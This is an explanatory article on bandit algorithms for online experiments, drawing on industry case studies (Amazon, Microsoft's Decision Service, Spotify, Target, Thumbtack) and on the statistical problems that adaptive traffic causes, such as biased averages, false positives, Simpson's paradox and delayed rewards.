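*An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon used a bandit to design a message promoting one of its services. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points, a response for accepting and a response for declining. There were three images and two versions of each other part, which made 48 possible layouts.

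For 12 days, the team divided visitors at random among three bandits, each receiving tens of thousands of views a day. One treated the 48 layouts as unrelated arms. Another chose each part of the page separately. The third, the team's own algorithm, estimated the effect of each part and of each pair of parts, in case a title worked better with a particular image. All three used Thompson sampling and updated their estimates daily after midnight.

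The bandit with 48 unrelated arms had barely settled on a layout by the end, because it couldn't use results from one layout to estimate how the others would perform. The bandit that treated the parts separately settled on a layout in three days, and the team's algorithm settled on the same one in nine. The pairings of parts mattered little on this page, but they did matter in a follow-up on the mobile site. Sales were 21% higher with the winning layout than with the median layout, and 44% higher than with the worst.

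Hill and colleagues estimate that an A/B test of all 48 layouts would have taken 66 days to detect a difference of 5%. The number of visitors a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it must detect, so a test designed to find gains of 20% would take about four days, although it might not distinguish between the best few layouts. The 21% is a comparison with the median of the new layouts, so it doesn't show how much Amazon gained over the message it would otherwise have used.

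People wrote every part of Amazon's message, but in a recent Google system, software produces the arms as well as choosing among them. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a major video platform picks the preview image for billions of short videos whose creators didn't supply one. The software divides each video into segments, discards blurred frames, and uses a model of visual quality along with safety and policy checks to take the highest-scoring frame from each segment. This leaves fewer than ten candidates per video, and a separate bandit for each video chooses among them using Thompson sampling.

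Google tested the whole system in an ordinary A/B test, starting with about 5% of users. The control group saw the old default, a frame from the middle of the video. With the bandit, clicks that led to longer viewing or positive reactions such as likes rose by 1.72%. Showing the candidate frames at random lowered the same measure by 0.86%, so the gain came from learning which frame worked. The test let people review the algorithm even though they couldn't look at the billions of thumbnails it chose.

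A bandit doesn't necessarily find a better winner than an even split of traffic does. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a promotional e-mail with 50 versions, 10 by human writers and 40 by an AI model. People reviewed the versions before Meta's system sent the e-mail to 5.1 million recipients. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one.

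To isolate the bandit's contribution, the team ran simulations with 40 of the versions and the open rates from the real campaign. With 100,000 messages, Thompson sampling and an even split both found a version that beat the best human one in nearly every run. But the bandit's regret per message was about 65% lower, because fewer people received the weak versions.

### Where a bandit fits

That advantage matters most for short-lived content. A news headline or a one-day sale may be over before an A/B test produces an answer, so the company can benefit from the best version only during the test. Bandits are also more useful when there are many variants. With 50 variants and an even split, 98% of people see something other than the best one.

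Rewards have to arrive quickly too, because a bandit can't respond to results it doesn't have yet. Clicks arrive in seconds, but a customer's total spending may take years to observe. Stitch Fix therefore trains a model to predict a client's lifetime value from early signs, such as the size of an order and the client's feedback on it, and uses the prediction as the reward. The bandit then learns quickly, but it favors the options with the highest predicted value, which may not turn out to be the most valuable.

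Stitch Fix built bandits into the platform that already ran its A/B tests. Its data scientists write the function that estimates each variant's reward, and the platform uses the estimates to set each variant's share of traffic. The website requests a setting, such as a button color, in the same way whether a test or a bandit chooses the value. Amadio also suggests leaving bandits running indefinitely, with new variants replacing the ones that do badly, which would leave no final result for anyone to review.

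Spotify decided against bandits for changes to its product. Its *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* recommends them for choosing ads, headlines and landing pages, where a single fast metric is enough and a slightly worse choice does no lasting harm. A product change can raise engagement but lower revenue, and a bandit rewarded only for engagement will show that change to more users. Engineers can add revenue to the reward, but they have to think of it beforehand. On Spotify's platform, a person reviews any change that does well on its main metric but fails a guardrail. Spotify also wants to know how large an effect is, which is harder to estimate when traffic shares change during the experiment.

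The software company Statsig presents the missing review as a benefit. Its *Introducing Autotune* (2022) describes a bandit that splits traffic evenly for the first day, then uses Thompson sampling, and sends all traffic to one variant once it is 95% confident that it has found the winner. Statsig used it to test four wordings of a button on its own website. After 55 days and 444 clicks, the bandit chose "Get a Live Demo", which had a 53% higher click rate than the existing text. The winner received 58% of the views during the test, compared with 25% under an even split, and Statsig says the process involved "no decision making overhead". Spotify and Statsig both sell experimentation software, so each has a commercial reason to recommend its own approach. Skipping the review seems reasonable for the wording of a button, since anyone at the company could see all four texts before the test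 began.

### A bug that wins the traffic

Looking at the variants beforehand doesn't help if the mistake is in the data. Such mistakes are common enough in real tests, as the cases at Skype and OneNote showed. Suppose page A converts 5.0% of its visitors and page B converts 4.8%, but a bug in B's code logs one conversion in ten twice. If each page gets 50,000 visitors, 2,500 convert on A and 2,400 on B. The bug adds 240 conversions to B's log, for a total of 2,640 and an apparent rate of 5.28%.

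A Thompson sampler that started from Beta(1, 1) now has the distributions

$$\theta_A \sim \text{Beta}(2501,\,47501), \qquad \theta_B \sim \text{Beta}(2641,\,47361).$$

Their means are 5.00% and 5.28%. With this many visitors both are close to normal curves, with standard deviations of about 0.097 and 0.100 percentage points. The difference between the two rates therefore has a mean of 0.28 points and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.097^2 + 0.100^2} \approx 0.14$, so

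$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.28}{0.14}\right) = \Phi(2.0) \approx 0.98,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. B gets about 98% of the next visitors. With correct logging, it would have got about 7%.

The probability rises gradually. If both pages receive equal traffic up to each point and convert at exactly their average rates, it develops like this:

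| Visitors to each page | Conversions logged for A | Conversions logged for B | Probability that B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 264 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 528 | 81% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,056 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,640 | 98% |

More data won't correct the mistake, because the new data contain the same bug. Over the next million visitors, the shop would lose nearly 2,000 conversions compared with showing everyone A, while its dashboard would show roughly 2,800 extra conversions from B. The proofs about regret still hold, but they apply to the logged reward. By that measure the bandit has almost no regret, because it has found the page with the higher logged rate. Its true regret grows by about two conversions for every 1,000 visitors who see B.

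An A/B test would make the same statistical error. The test statistic for these figures is 2.005, just above the 1.96 needed for significance, so the report would show B as the winner. But B would still be on half the traffic when the test ended, and somebody would have to decide whether to ship it. A hurried reviewer might approve it, but one who knew Twyman's law might ask why the apparent gain was as large as 5.6%. Checking the logged conversions against the shop's payment records would reveal the 240 duplicates.

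The bandit spreads the decision over many small shifts in traffic. When B's share goes from 74% to 81%, nobody has to approve the change, and there is no obvious reason to investigate that day rather than another. By the time B has 98% of visitors, it has effectively shipped. If the platform also switches all traffic at 95% confidence, B ships even earlier, at about 34,000 visitors per page under an even split.

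The shop can restore the missing step by having the software return to an even split when B reaches the same 95% threshold. A named person would then have to explain the result before B's share could increase again. If B really is better, a day at an even split with 10,000 visitors would produce about 14 fewer conversions than showing everyone B, based on the rates in the log, which is a small loss for the chance to check the payment records.

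## Contextual bandits: a rule for each user instead of one winner

An ordinary bandit looks for one winner, even when different versions work better for different users. Suppose half of a shop's visitors use phones and half use computers. Page A turns 6% of phone visitors into buyers but only 4% of computer visitors, and page B does the reverse. Both pages average 5%, so an A/B test finds no overall difference, and a bandit gains nothing by favoring either page. A rule that shows A on phones and B on computers would sell to 6% of all visitors.

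A contextual bandit learns rules like this from live traffic. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (Kruijswijk, van Emden and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle that repeats for every visitor. The software observes a context, which is the available information about the user and the situation, such as the device or the time of day. It then chooses an action, such as which page to show, and receives a reward. A policy is the rule that maps each context to an action, or to a probability for each action. Both "A on phones, B on computers" and "always show A" are policies. Most of the difficulties with contextual bandits arise because the software cannot observe whether a visitor who saw A would have bought from B.

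### LinUCB and Yahoo's front page

With two devices, a company could simply run two bandits. Once it also uses age, location and reading history, there are too many combinations, and most of them have hardly any visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, dealt with this by assuming that each piece of information about a reader adds a fixed amount to an article's expected click rate. Their algorithm, LinUCB, describes the reader as a list of numbers $x$ and learns a list of weights $\theta_a$ for each article $a$. The expected click rate is $x^\top\theta_a$, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The algorithm works as follows:

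1. For each article, the software keeps a matrix $A_a$, which records what kinds of readers have seen it, and a vector $b_a$, which records what kinds have clicked. $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and $b_a$ as zeros.
2. It estimates the weights as $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}b_a$. This is ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that keeps the weights small while data are scarce.
3. When a reader arrives, it gives every article the score

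$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

4. It shows the article with the highest score and observes the reward $r$. For that article only, it adds $xx^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r\,x$ to $b_a$.

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, as in UCB1, but it depends on the reader as well as the article. Engineers choose $\alpha$, which sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose the software knows only whether a reader is under 40. An article has been shown to 99 younger readers, five of whom clicked, and three older readers, none of whom did. For the next younger reader, the predicted click rate is 5/100 and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{100}$. For an older reader, the prediction is zero but the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{4}$, five times as large. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the score is 0.07 for the younger reader and 0.10 for the older one. The article scores higher for older readers, although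 none has clicked on it, because three readers are too few to judge by.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown some visitors articles picked at random. The team went through the log of these visits and let LinUCB choose an article for each one. They counted the result, and let the algorithm learn from it, only when it chose the article the visitor had seen. They skipped the other visits. Because the articles had been picked at random, the remaining visits were a fair sample.

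On a week of data, about 36 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored who the reader was. The test replayed old Yahoo traffic, so LinUCB never chose an article for a live visitor. Coarse personalization was enough for most of the gain, since sorting readers into five groups and running a separate UCB bandit in each one gained 11.6%.

### Explore, log, learn, deploy

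Replay discards most of the log, because with 20 articles the algorithm agrees with a random choice only once in 20 visits. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which uses its data more fully. The system repeats four steps. It explores by sometimes choosing an action at random instead of following its current policy. It logs the context, the action, the reward and the propensity, which is the probability with which it chose that action. It learns a better policy from these records, and then it deploys that policy.

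Without the propensity, the log would give a misleading click rate. Imagine a news site with 1,000 sports fans and 1,000 other readers. Fans click on a certain sports story 10% of the time and other readers 1% of the time, so showing it to everyone would give a click rate of 5.5%. The site's current policy shows the story to fans with probability 0.8 and to other readers with probability 0.1. The log then contains 800 views by fans with 80 clicks, and 100 views by other readers with one click. Dividing clicks by views gives 81/900, or 9%, which is too high because most of the views came from fans.

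Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by giving more weight to events that were unlikely to happen. For a policy $\pi$ and $N$ logged events,

$$\text{ips}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the propensity. For the sports story, each fan's click counts as 1/0.8 and the other reader's click as 1/0.1. The total is 110, and dividing it by 2,000 readers gives the correct 5.5%.

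The method also gives an estimate from a tiny log, but an unreliable one. In a log of ten events, the software showed action $b$ twice, each time with a propensity of 0.2, and one of the two visitors clicked. The estimated click rate for the policy "always show $b$" is then (1/10)(1/0.2) = 0.5, or 50%. The estimate would have been 100% if both visitors had clicked and zero if neither had. Over millions of events, this random variation averages out.

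This estimate doesn't require running "always show $b$". Calculating from logged data how an untried policy would have performed is called off-policy evaluation. It can be used to evaluate policies that nobody had thought of when the data was collected, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that were run.

### A billion policies from one log

An A/B test of $K$ policies splits the users into $K$ groups, so each additional policy leaves fewer users for the others. With off-policy evaluation, all the policies share the same log. The margin of error that covers all $K$ estimates at once, with probability $1-\delta$, is proportional to

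$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon N}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability that the exploring software gives to any action.

The logarithm appears because the probability that an estimate is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially as data accumulate. To be equally sure that none of $K$ estimates is off by that much, an analyst needs each one's probability of error to be $K$ times smaller, which takes extra data proportional only to $\ln K$. At 95% confidence, going from a thousand policies to a million takes about 70% more data. In an A/B test, the same increase would take more than a thousand times as many users.

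Agarwal and colleagues give the example of testing a billion policies with as much data as 21 A/B tests would need. The 21 presumably comes from the natural logarithm of a billion, which is 20.7.

The comparison leaves out $\varepsilon$, which can matter a lot. On Microsoft's news site MSN, the software explored on 33% of requests. With 30 articles, that guarantees each article only about 1.1% of the traffic. The estimate for a policy that favors articles the current policy rarely picks would have to rely on roughly that 1%, so an A/B test with half the users on each policy may well be more precise for comparing just two policies. The shared log is better for comparing many policies.

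### Results on live sites

MSN used the Decision Service to order the stories on its home page. Editors had previously chosen the order, and their choices had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. In a two-week A/B test against the editors' order, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% in a section called the Slate. In the Panel, which had ten times as much traffic, the gain was 5.3%. Long-term measures such as sessions per user, the metric Bing had adopted after its ranking bug, stayed level or improved. In early 2016, MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users.

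Two smaller customers also reported gains. At the media site Complex, which had about 35,000 events a day, the service did more than 30% better than the editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which picks landing pages for ads inside apps, earned 18% more revenue than with an epsilon-greedy bandit that also learned from clicks but ignored who was clicking. That makes its result the best evidence for the value of context. MSN and Complex compared the service with human editors, so part of their gain may have come from reacting quickly to clicks, which an ordinary bandit also does.

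According to Microsoft's *Multiworld Testing* project page, a version for outside customers entered public preview in May 2017. It was a forerunner of Azure Personalizer, a later cloud product.

### How editors could override it

MSN's editors still selected and ranked the pool of articles the service could choose from, typically a few dozen. They could also lock a story in place, for instance when news broke, and the service could not then change what appeared in that position.

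A lock can corrupt the log. If the software picks one story with probability 0.6 and the editors replace it with another, a poorly designed system records the editors' story with a propensity of 0.6, which belongs to the story they replaced. To measure the effect of such errors, Agarwal and colleagues overrode 10% of the actions in a day of MSN training data. The policy's estimated performance in training then differed by a factor of three from its performance on held-out test data. With correct records, the two agreed to within 5%. The Decision Service therefore logs its choice and the propensity when it makes the choice, before any later step can change them.

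The same log supports real-time safeguards. As clicks arrive, the software updates its estimates for the live policy and for simple alternatives, such as always showing the editors' top story. A dashboard can display the comparison about ten seconds after an event completes. A company could have the software roll back a new policy if the previous one would have done better, or send an alert if the live policy falls behind a safe baseline. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the comparison by replaying MSN data. Several customers planned to add alerts, but none had them in production yet.

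The service also records which version of the policy made each decision and how it drew its random numbers, so engineers can rerun a decision exactly. This helped them trace a poorly performing MSN model to a bug in the learning software.

A logging bug like the shop's double-counted purchases would mislead these safeguards too, because they rely on the same logged rewards.

### Reviewing a rule that keeps changing

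A reviewer at Bing could check the new ad layout by opening a page. MSN's servers, by contrast, received a new model every five minutes, up to 288 a day, and each one could order the page differently for millions of readers. Holding a model back for review would have lost clicks. In a test on three days of MSN data, a policy trained on the first day got only 73% of a fresh policy's click rate on the second day and 46% on the third.

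*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes more slowly. The American retailer Target uses LinUCB to arrange its product pages, with a new model every day. People drew up a list of 18 recommendation modules, such as "Users also Viewed", and the bandit picks seven and orders them. For a product on sale it might show "Save on similar items", and for an Apple Watch a row of best-selling Apple products. In an A/B test of almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app. The control group saw one fixed order for every product, so the test can't separate the benefit of using context from the benefit of finding a better order for everyone.

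A reviewer at Target can still check every module, the information about users and products that the bandit receives, and how often each module ends up on top. The reviewer can also check the reward, which may contain the most important decision. Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company, extended a contextual bandit to its whole user base from May 2025. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) gives the weights in that bandit's reward as 1.0 for revenue and 0.5 each for short-term engagement and long-term retention. People can read and debate these three weights, which they can't do with the choices the bandit makes for each user.

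An average can hide harm to some users. Suppose a new policy raises the conversion rate from 5.0% to 5.5% for 90% of users and lowers it to 4.0% for the other 10%. The overall rate rises to 5.35%, an improvement of 7%, and a reviewer who sees only that number will approve the policy. A reviewer can use the log to calculate the result for each group, but someone has to think of the right groups.

Outbrain uses LinUCB to choose among designs for the boxes that display its recommended links on publishers' websites. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019) describes two tests the company uses to check that its policies behave consistently. Users with similar contexts should get a similar mix of designs, and the mix for any one context shouldn't change much from hour to hour once the bandit has settled. A policy that fails either test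 may be reacting to chance patterns in the data. A consistent policy can still optimize for the wrong thing, so a reviewer would want other checks too.

Outbrain also imposes business rules directly. For example, a rule might forbid showing too many items of the same type in a row, and the software then picks the highest-scoring option the rule allows. Such rules apply to every version of the policy, including those nobody examines.

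### Estimates that need a live test

Off-policy evaluation requires every relevant action to have had some chance of being chosen. LinUCB alone doesn't ensure this, because between updates it always shows the highest-scoring action for a given context. Every other action has a propensity of zero, and no weighting can recover results that were never observed. A company can solve this by adding a small amount of random traffic. Rath and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic, as a general claim, when they call offline comparison of bandit algorithms inherently infeasible for this reason and rely on live A/B tests.

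Spotify uses a contextual bandit on its Home page to choose the balance between music and podcasts for each user. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bandit explores 1.5% of the time. The team first used a week of logs to compare it with an older method that matched each user's habits over the past 90 days. They capped each event's weight, because an event with a propensity of 0.001 would otherwise count 1,000 times. Capping makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased.

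In the offline estimate, the bandit was 7.2% better at predicting what users would play from the top of the page. Spotify then ran an A/B test, in which total listening time rose by 1.28% and the share of users who started something from the Home page rose by 1.54%. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025. The team used the logs to drop weaker candidates with little effort, and used the live test to measure effects on listening that the offline comparison hadn't covered.

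Data from an ordinary A/B test can serve the same purpose, because the test assigned its variants with known probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using such data to estimate whether a contextual bandit would be worth building.

The estimates can still mislead people. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that chose among about five push notifications at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services. A policy that picks one message for each user matches the randomly chosen message in the log only about a fifth of the time, so its estimate is noisy, and a carelessly calculated margin of error can make every candidate look like an improvement. With correct margins, none of the candidates clearly beat the existing policy.

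A company can easily overestimate the benefit of personalization. In simulated data where every user responded in the same way, a contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned which options were better for everyone. It had no advantage over the best single option.

The most serious problem at Thumbtack was the reward. Conversions took weeks to arrive, so the bandit learned from a same-day signal instead. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert later, so it seemed a sensible choice. But the messages that produced the most same-day signals tended to convert worst. This can happen if active users both respond quickly and buy more whatever message they get, while an attention-grabbing message draws responses from people who won't buy. The pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only five messages, and Lee, Dash and colleagues treat it as an anecdote.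 Still, checking whether the signal predicts conversions across messages as well as across users takes little effort, and a person can do it before the bandit goes live.

Thumbtack later deployed a bandit with a better reward and continued to choose messages at random for 10% of its traffic. The main business result did not improve. The team attributes this to the five messages working about equally well for the users who produced most of the conversions, in which case no policy could have gained much by choosing among them.

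Even a live test needs care when the system being tested learns. Meta tested a bandit that occasionally recommended short videos on topics a user had rarely seen. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* why a normal A/B test was biased against it. Both groups got recommendations from a model trained on everyone's data, so the control group benefited from what the bandit discovered without being shown the exploratory videos that did poorly. The groups shared the model for the first three weeks, and the bandit took a lead in video plays that then shrank. Meta then trained a separate model for each group for two weeks, and the lead grew again, to around 0.5%.

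## What adaptive traffic does to the evidence

A bandit produces a table much like the one from an A/B test, listing how many visitors saw each version and how many of them bought. The usual analysis, which divides purchases by visitors and tests whether the rates differ significantly, assumes that the size of each group did not depend on the results. A bandit changes the group sizes in response to the results, which distorts both the purchase rates and the significance test.

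### Why the averages come out too low

Suppose an arm succeeds half the time. The software tries it once, and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded. There are three possible records:

| Record | Probability | Average success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

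The individual attempts are fair. Across 1,000 such arms, we would expect 1,500 attempts and 750 successes, or half. But an arm gets a second attempt only if its first succeeds. That second attempt can only lower the arm's average or leave it unchanged, and an arm that fails first never gets a chance to raise its average.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the same thing happens with bandits in general. They need two conditions. If the algorithm would choose an arm with a poor record, it would also choose it with a better one, all else being equal. And when it passes over an arm, that arm's exact results don't affect which of the others it picks. Then for every arm $a$ and any number of visitors $T$,

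$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_a(T)] \le \mu_a,$$

where $\hat\mu_a(T)$ is the arm's observed average and $\mu_a$ its true one. The two sides are equal only if the number of visitors who see the arm doesn't depend on the arm's own results, as in an A/B test. The theorem covers epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB, and the team extended it to Thompson sampling.

If every arm were underestimated by the same amount, the comparison between them would still be right. Nie and colleagues show with a tiny example that this isn't so. Two arms get one visitor each, and a third visitor sees whichever arm is ahead, or arm 1 if they are tied. The biases are

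$$-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

With true rates of 90% and 80%, the estimate for arm 1 is on average 3.6 points too low and the estimate for arm 2 is 0.8 points too low, so the expected gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.2. With true rates of 20% and 10%, the expected gap grows from 10 points to 12.8.

The theorem applies to an arm picked in advance. A company that reports only the arm with the highest average introduces an opposite, upward error, because that arm is more likely to have been lucky.

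### False alarms and missed differences

Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, measured how often these distortions lead to a wrong conclusion. They simulated experiments with 785 participants, enough to detect the difference between success rates of 45% and 55% about 80% of the time when participants are split evenly. For each assignment method, they ran 5,000 simulations in which the arms had equal success rates and 5,000 with that difference, then applied the same 5% significance test.

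| Assignment | False positives when both arms succeed 50% of the time | Real differences detected (45% against 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Even random split | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ = 10% | 6.3% | 39.2% |

The extra false positives occur when two arms are equally good but one starts badly by chance. Thompson sampling then shows that arm less often, so its average stays too low while the other arm's average becomes more precise, and the gap starts to look real. Running the experiment longer doesn't fix this, since few of the additional participants see the unlucky arm. The bandits also miss more real differences, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

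In *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) report that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points with 80% power takes about 200 people with an even split, but can take about 2,000 with Thompson sampling. Participants get better results on average under Thompson sampling than under an even split, even among the first 200.

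An uneven split fixed in advance doesn't have to reduce power. In *Multi Armed Bandit vs. A/B Tests in E-commence*, Xiang, West and colleagues (2022) proposed a fixed allocation for two arms with yes-or-no rewards. According to Li, Rafferty and colleagues, this allocation guarantees at least as much power as an even split.

### When conditions change

Changing conditions can reverse a comparison. Suppose a shop splits 10,000 visitors evenly between pages A and B on the first day, and a bandit then moves most of the traffic to page B. On the second day, fewer people buy from either page, perhaps because it is a weekend.

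| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 550 of 5,000 (11%) |
| Day two | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 540 of 9,000 (6%) |
| Both days | 550 of 6,000 (9.2%) | 1,090 of 14,000 (7.8%) |

B is better on both days but looks worse overall, because most of its visitors came on the bad day. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Splitting traffic evenly on both days would have avoided it, because each page would have had the same share of its visitors on the bad day.

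A Thompson sampler that keeps only two running totals per page makes the same mistake. After the second day, it calculates a probability of less than 0.1% that B is better. On a third day like the second, nearly all 10,000 visitors would see A, and the shop would lose about 100 purchases. By evening A's overall rate would have fallen to about 6.6%, so the sampler would switch back to B.

An analyst can avoid the error by comparing the pages within each day. Inverse propensity scoring also works, giving 7.5% for A and 8.5% for B, the correct one-point difference.

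Conditions also change when a feature's novelty wears off. In *On Experimentation in Software-Intensive Systems*, Mattos (2021) simulated an app with a new voice for its assistant. On launch day, 12% of users tried the new voice, compared with 10% for the old one, but the new voice's rate fell by half a percentage point a day until it levelled off at 7%. After 20 days, none of the simulated A/B tests picked the new voice. Some of the bandits did, even under the same significance test, because they had collected much of their data while the voice was still a novelty.

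*Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* reports that bandits produce more false positives, especially when different kinds of students take part at different times.

### Slow rewards

A bandit also favors arms whose rewards arrive quickly. Suppose 5% of one page's visitors eventually buy, but half of those buyers take a day to decide. On a second page, only 4.5% buy, but they all buy at once. If the software counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure, after an hour the first page appears to convert only 2.5% of its visitors, and the bandit moves traffic to the second page even though it sells to fewer people overall.

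Agarwal and colleagues saw a form of this in news recommendation, where fast clicks on clickbait could temporarily bias the system toward those articles. Their Decision Service therefore waits a fixed time before learning from any event, ten minutes for MSN, and records a reward of zero if no click has arrived by then. To see what happens without the wait, they took a day of MSN data and moved the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The resulting policy's predicted performance was 1.3 times its performance on test data, or 1.7 times with a constant learning rate.

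Using the same waiting period for every variant removes the advantage of faster responses within that period, but later responses still count as zero. Ten minutes is long enough for clicks on news but far too short for purchases that take a day. Waiting a day would slow the bandit's learning, which would remove much of the reason to use one for news.

### What companies found

Mattos and two colleagues interviewed 11 specialists at five companies in 2017 and 2018, after hearing that firms used bandits less than the research literature would suggest. One company had made a few decisions with an outside vendor's bandit tool before it compared the results with those of an A/B testing tool. The results differed so much that the company started an investigation. Simple bandit tools like this one report which version did best without giving a confidence interval, so they pick a winner even when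 two versions are equally good.

Bandits also make it harder to check the data. Unequal group sizes exposed the reporting bug in OneNote, but a bandit makes the groups unequal by design. A data scientist at another of the five companies told the interviewers that "if we can't run quality checks, we don't trust our data". Mattos concludes that the group-size check is impossible with a bandit, but it is still possible if the algorithm chooses at random and logs its propensities. If the bandit showed page B with probability 0.5 to 5,000 visitors and 0.9 to another 10,000, about 11,500 of them should appear in the log for B. A count of 11,000 would point to missing data.

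Returning visitors were another problem. If a company keeps showing each person the same version, as in an A/B test, some people stay on a version that the bandit has otherwise dropped. If it moves them to another version, they see the product change, and the later results partly reflect what they saw before.

Eleven interviews can't show how common these problems are, and two of the five companies sold experimentation tools. The interviewers chose people with experience of both methods, so inexperience probably doesn't explain what they found.

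### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to guarantee every arm a minimum share of the traffic. Li, Rafferty and colleagues simulated this using data from an experiment in which students read one of six messages about exam stress. They required 80% power and corrected the significance tests for adaptive assignment:

| Assignment | Participants needed | Average exam score out of 100 |
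|---|---|---|
| Even split | 906 | 80.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 4,186 | 82.6 |
| 30% at random, the rest by Thompson sampling | 1,338 | 81.6 |

The mixed design gives each message at least 5% of the students. It achieves slightly more than half of Thompson sampling's improvement in scores and uses 432 more participants than an even split. The best mix depends on how expensive additional participants are, which the experimenter has to specify. The algorithm in Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, instead sets the mix from the data. It assigns more people evenly when the arms seem to differ by less than a chosen threshold, because showing the worse arm then reduces the reward only slightly.

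To apply the correction in the table, an analyst simulates the same bandit many times on identical arms, records how large the test statistic gets by chance, and uses that value as the threshold in place of 1.96. When Williams and colleagues tried a version of this, false positives fell to 4.5%, but the test detected only 17.4% of real differences. Li, Rafferty and colleagues detected 52% in a problem of similar difficulty, so the detection rate seems to depend heavily on how the analyst builds the test.

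Other methods reweight the data. Inverse propensity scoring removes the bias in the averages, but a few heavily weighted purchases can dominate the estimate, which then no longer follows the normal curve that the usual confidence interval assumes. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that starts from a prediction of each arm's reward and corrects it with the observed results. The method also adjusts the weights so that no observation contributes too much to the variance, which makes ordinary confidence intervals approximately valid again in large samples. It needs accurate propensities, and it can't recover information about an arm that hardly anyone saw.

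*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) applies a similar idea to estimating how much a learned policy improves results. Its method trains a policy on the early data, evaluates it on the next participants, and repeats this as the data accumulate. The paper proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

If the traffic shares change only once a day, the last day is an ordinary randomized experiment that an analyst can analyze on its own, but this wastes the earlier data. In one simulated experiment in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023), a method that used all the data gave a confidence interval about 10% shorter than the one from the last batch alone. Another method, with a weaker guarantee, gave an interval 40% to 50% shorter.

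Anytime-valid inference remains valid under repeated checks and adaptive traffic. It works like a series of bets against a claim, such as that a page converts exactly 5% of its visitors, starting with one dollar. For each visitor who sees the page, the money is multiplied by $q/0.05$ if the visitor buys and by $(1-q)/0.95$ if not, where $q$ is a rate chosen before the result is known, such as 6%. If the claim is true, every bet is fair, whatever happened earlier and however the bandit assigned visitors to the page. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that with fair bets like these, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

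This protection usually requires more data than a single test at a planned time. Comparing two pages also requires more elaborate bets. Li, Rafferty and colleagues note that such tests work with any bandit but cover a limited set of hypotheses.

Engineers can also change the bandit itself. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) widens the distributions the algorithm draws from, which makes standard inference valid but sends more traffic to worse arms. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) assigns some initial probability to the arms being equal. In its simulations, this lowered the false positive rate somewhat, but the confidence intervals still missed the true difference too often in most conditions.

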